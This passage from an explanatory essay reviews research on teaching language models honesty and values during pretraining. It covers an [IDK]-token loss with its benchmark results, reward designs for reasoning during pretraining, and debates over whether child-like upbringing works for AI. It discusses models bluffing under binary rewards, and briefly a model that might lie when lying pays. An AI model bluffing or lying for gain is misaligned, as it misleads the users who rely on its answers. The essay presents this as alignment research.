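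Results from smaller projects on compassion are also mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) argue in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that training on documents is especially effective for lasting alignment, but acknowledge that they couldn't compare it cleanly with training on instructions. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion taught in mid-training weakened during post-training, more in some domains than in others.

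Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, and for bluffing this is the most important gap. Even a model with good early lessons might learn to bluff if the reward favours guessing.

Their tests also provide little evidence about factual honesty. A model can choose to report a fabricated drug trial rather than hide it and still make up a birthday. Both teams measured choices between given options, and Minder and colleagues inferred these choices from the models' probabilities because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

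### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce bluffing more directly. They added an [IDK] token to a model's vocabulary and changed the pretraining loss so that the model would learn to use this token when the model was likely to be wrong.

In ordinary pretraining, the whole target is the token that really comes next. In their version, if the model's favourite is a different token, part of the target moves to [IDK]:

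share moved = ½ × (1 − p(true token) ÷ p(model's favourite token))

If a model completing "Mia Holdner's birthday is" gives the right date a probability of 10% and its top choice, a wrong date, 40%, then [IDK]'s share of the training target is ½ × (1 − 10/40), or 37.5%. The right date gets the other 62.5%, so the sentence teaches the model both the date and that it should have been unsure. If the right date is already the model's top choice, [IDK] gets no share, and an extra penalty discourages the model from putting any probability on it. The factor of ½ ensures that [IDK]'s share is never larger than the right date's.

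Kalai and colleagues' theory is compatible with this, because the new loss makes the model depart from its training text where the token it rates most likely is wrong. No expert has to identify what the model hasn't learned, since the model's own errors show this.

Cohen and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, another billion tokens of training with the new loss. These figures follow from their published results on factual sentences that the model had to complete:

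| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 52.0% → 52.0% | 48.0% → 19.7% |
| Google-RE (facts about people) | 48.1% → 40.6% | 51.9% → 16.5% |
| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 35.5% → 20.5% | 64.5% → 5.7% |

On trivia, the model lost no right answers overall and made less than half as many errors. On obscure facts it became much more cautious, giving 15 fewer right answers and 59 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This would lower its score on a binary test. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the improvement came from the new loss.

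Much of this improvement was possible without retraining. The researchers had the original model answer each question several times and abstain unless most of its answers agreed in meaning. It then got 20.4% of PopQA right and about 9% wrong, which is close to the result with [IDK]. But the new token is more convenient because the model can signal uncertainty in a single attempt.

A weakness of the loss is that it applies to every token, including places where many continuations would be fine. A model may be uncertain how a novelist will finish a sentence without lacking any factual knowledge. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. In their experiments, the method worked better in larger models, and training became unstable in the two smallest, with 70 and 160 million parameters.

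This training also came after pretraining, so it didn't test teaching honesty from the start. Cohen and colleagues wanted a model whose probabilities were already roughly calibrated. A new model is wrong about almost every token, so it might learn to overuse [IDK] before it had learned anything else. It may be better to teach a model some facts before teaching it to use [IDK].

### Practice during pretraining

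Lamentillo wants models to learn by trying things, as children do, but pretraining normally shows a model the answer without letting it work anything out. Two methods from 2025 add practice to this stage. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Qingxiu Dong and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and they reward it if the prediction matches the actual token. This turns any document into a set of questions with checkable answers, so nobody has to write exercises.

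The reward is a form of binary grading, so reinforcement of this kind could bring the incentive to bluff into pretraining.

Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia use a different reward in *RLP*. It measures how much the reasoning helped:

reward = log p(true token, with reasoning) − log p(true token, without reasoning)

If reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose instead the model knows nothing about a birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. If its reasoning then makes a wrong date more likely and lowers the probability of the right one to 0.1%, the reward is about −1.0. Reasoning that doesn't change the probabilities gets a reward of zero. This reward should discourage reasoning that makes a model falsely confident.

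Both papers mainly study reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, and both start with models already shaped by other training. It is therefore an open question whether either method changes how often a finished model bluffs, but the difference between the two rewards is a good reason to measure it.

### Is a model enough like a child?

#### Inborn drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, write in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that a baby's mind isn't blank, because the brain already contains drives that determine how the child will react to kindness, punishment or a lecture. They point to the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because human nature couldn't be changed that much. An AI with a different kind of mind would therefore react differently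 to the same upbringing.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in a 2008 essay on what he called the "detached lever fallacy". In a science-fiction story he had heard about, a captain finds a lever on an alien ship that makes the ship pass through solid objects. He pulls the lever off and installs it on his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky argued that a loving upbringing likewise depends on machinery in the child to have its effect.

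The experiments partly avoid this objection because they don't depend on a child's reactions. When a grandfather explains kindness to a child, the child's own feelings help turn the lesson into a value. The sample text by Aydin and colleagues already includes the child's agreement, and the model learns to predict it. Minder and colleagues likewise gave their model finished reflections to imitate, rather than relying on it to form its own.

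Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to this, arguing that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. Showing that a model predicts truthful choices doesn't prove that it would make them when it could gain from lying. This objection matters less for ordinary bluffing, because users benefit if a model reliably says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, whether or not anything in it resembles a child's wish to be honest.

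#### Nature and nurture

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri replies that training data and the training procedure matter more than the design of the network. For example, the best way to predict what a chatbot will say about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to study the network's parameters. Viteri also argues that capable minds tend to develop similar concepts because those concepts work, and expects the same of values to some extent.

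Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that an upbringing works only if the learner is suited to it. He imagined a chess program that wanders through a loving family's home looking for a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It would live in a child's surroundings but learn only chess. Children play with each other because they want to, he argued, and a programmer would have to build that desire into an AI. Viteri agreed that the programmer must build something in, but thought it could be quite little.

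The experiments support Viteri on a narrower point, that text has a large effect on a language model's choices, at least in a simple test. Tice and colleagues kept the network's design the same and changed about 1% of the text, and the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. Since every model had the same design, the experiments can't show that data matters more than design. They also can't settle Byrnes's objection, because a network trained to predict text is already a learner that picks up whatever the text contains.

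Children's way of learning may not be a good one to copy. Gwern points out that children given a free choice will watch the same video hundreds of times, and that their exploration of a new game looks mostly random. He doubts that their choice of material explains how they learn so much from so little.

#### The bitter lesson

Hand-designed teaching also has a poor record in AI. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems for chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Such methods might also outperform a carefully designed early curriculum for a language model.

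In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, the benefits of easy-to-hard ordering shrank as models grew. For values, the only comparison shows the opposite trend. Minder and colleagues found that early reflections led late ones by about 4 points on the risky dilemmas in their smaller setting, and by 19 in the larger one. But they tested only two settings, which differed in both model size and amount of text, and even the larger model was tiny compared with a leading chatbot.

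A developer with more computing power could also produce more of these lessons. People wrote only the constitution and the instructions, and a model wrote the reflections in about 51 million documents.

Sutton's examples are also about ability. In chess, a program with more computing power finds better moves because the rules define winning. Nothing in a large collection of text defines honesty in that way, and in Ren and colleagues' tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. So someone still has to choose what a model should do when it doesn't have the answer, and write that into its training text or its rewards.
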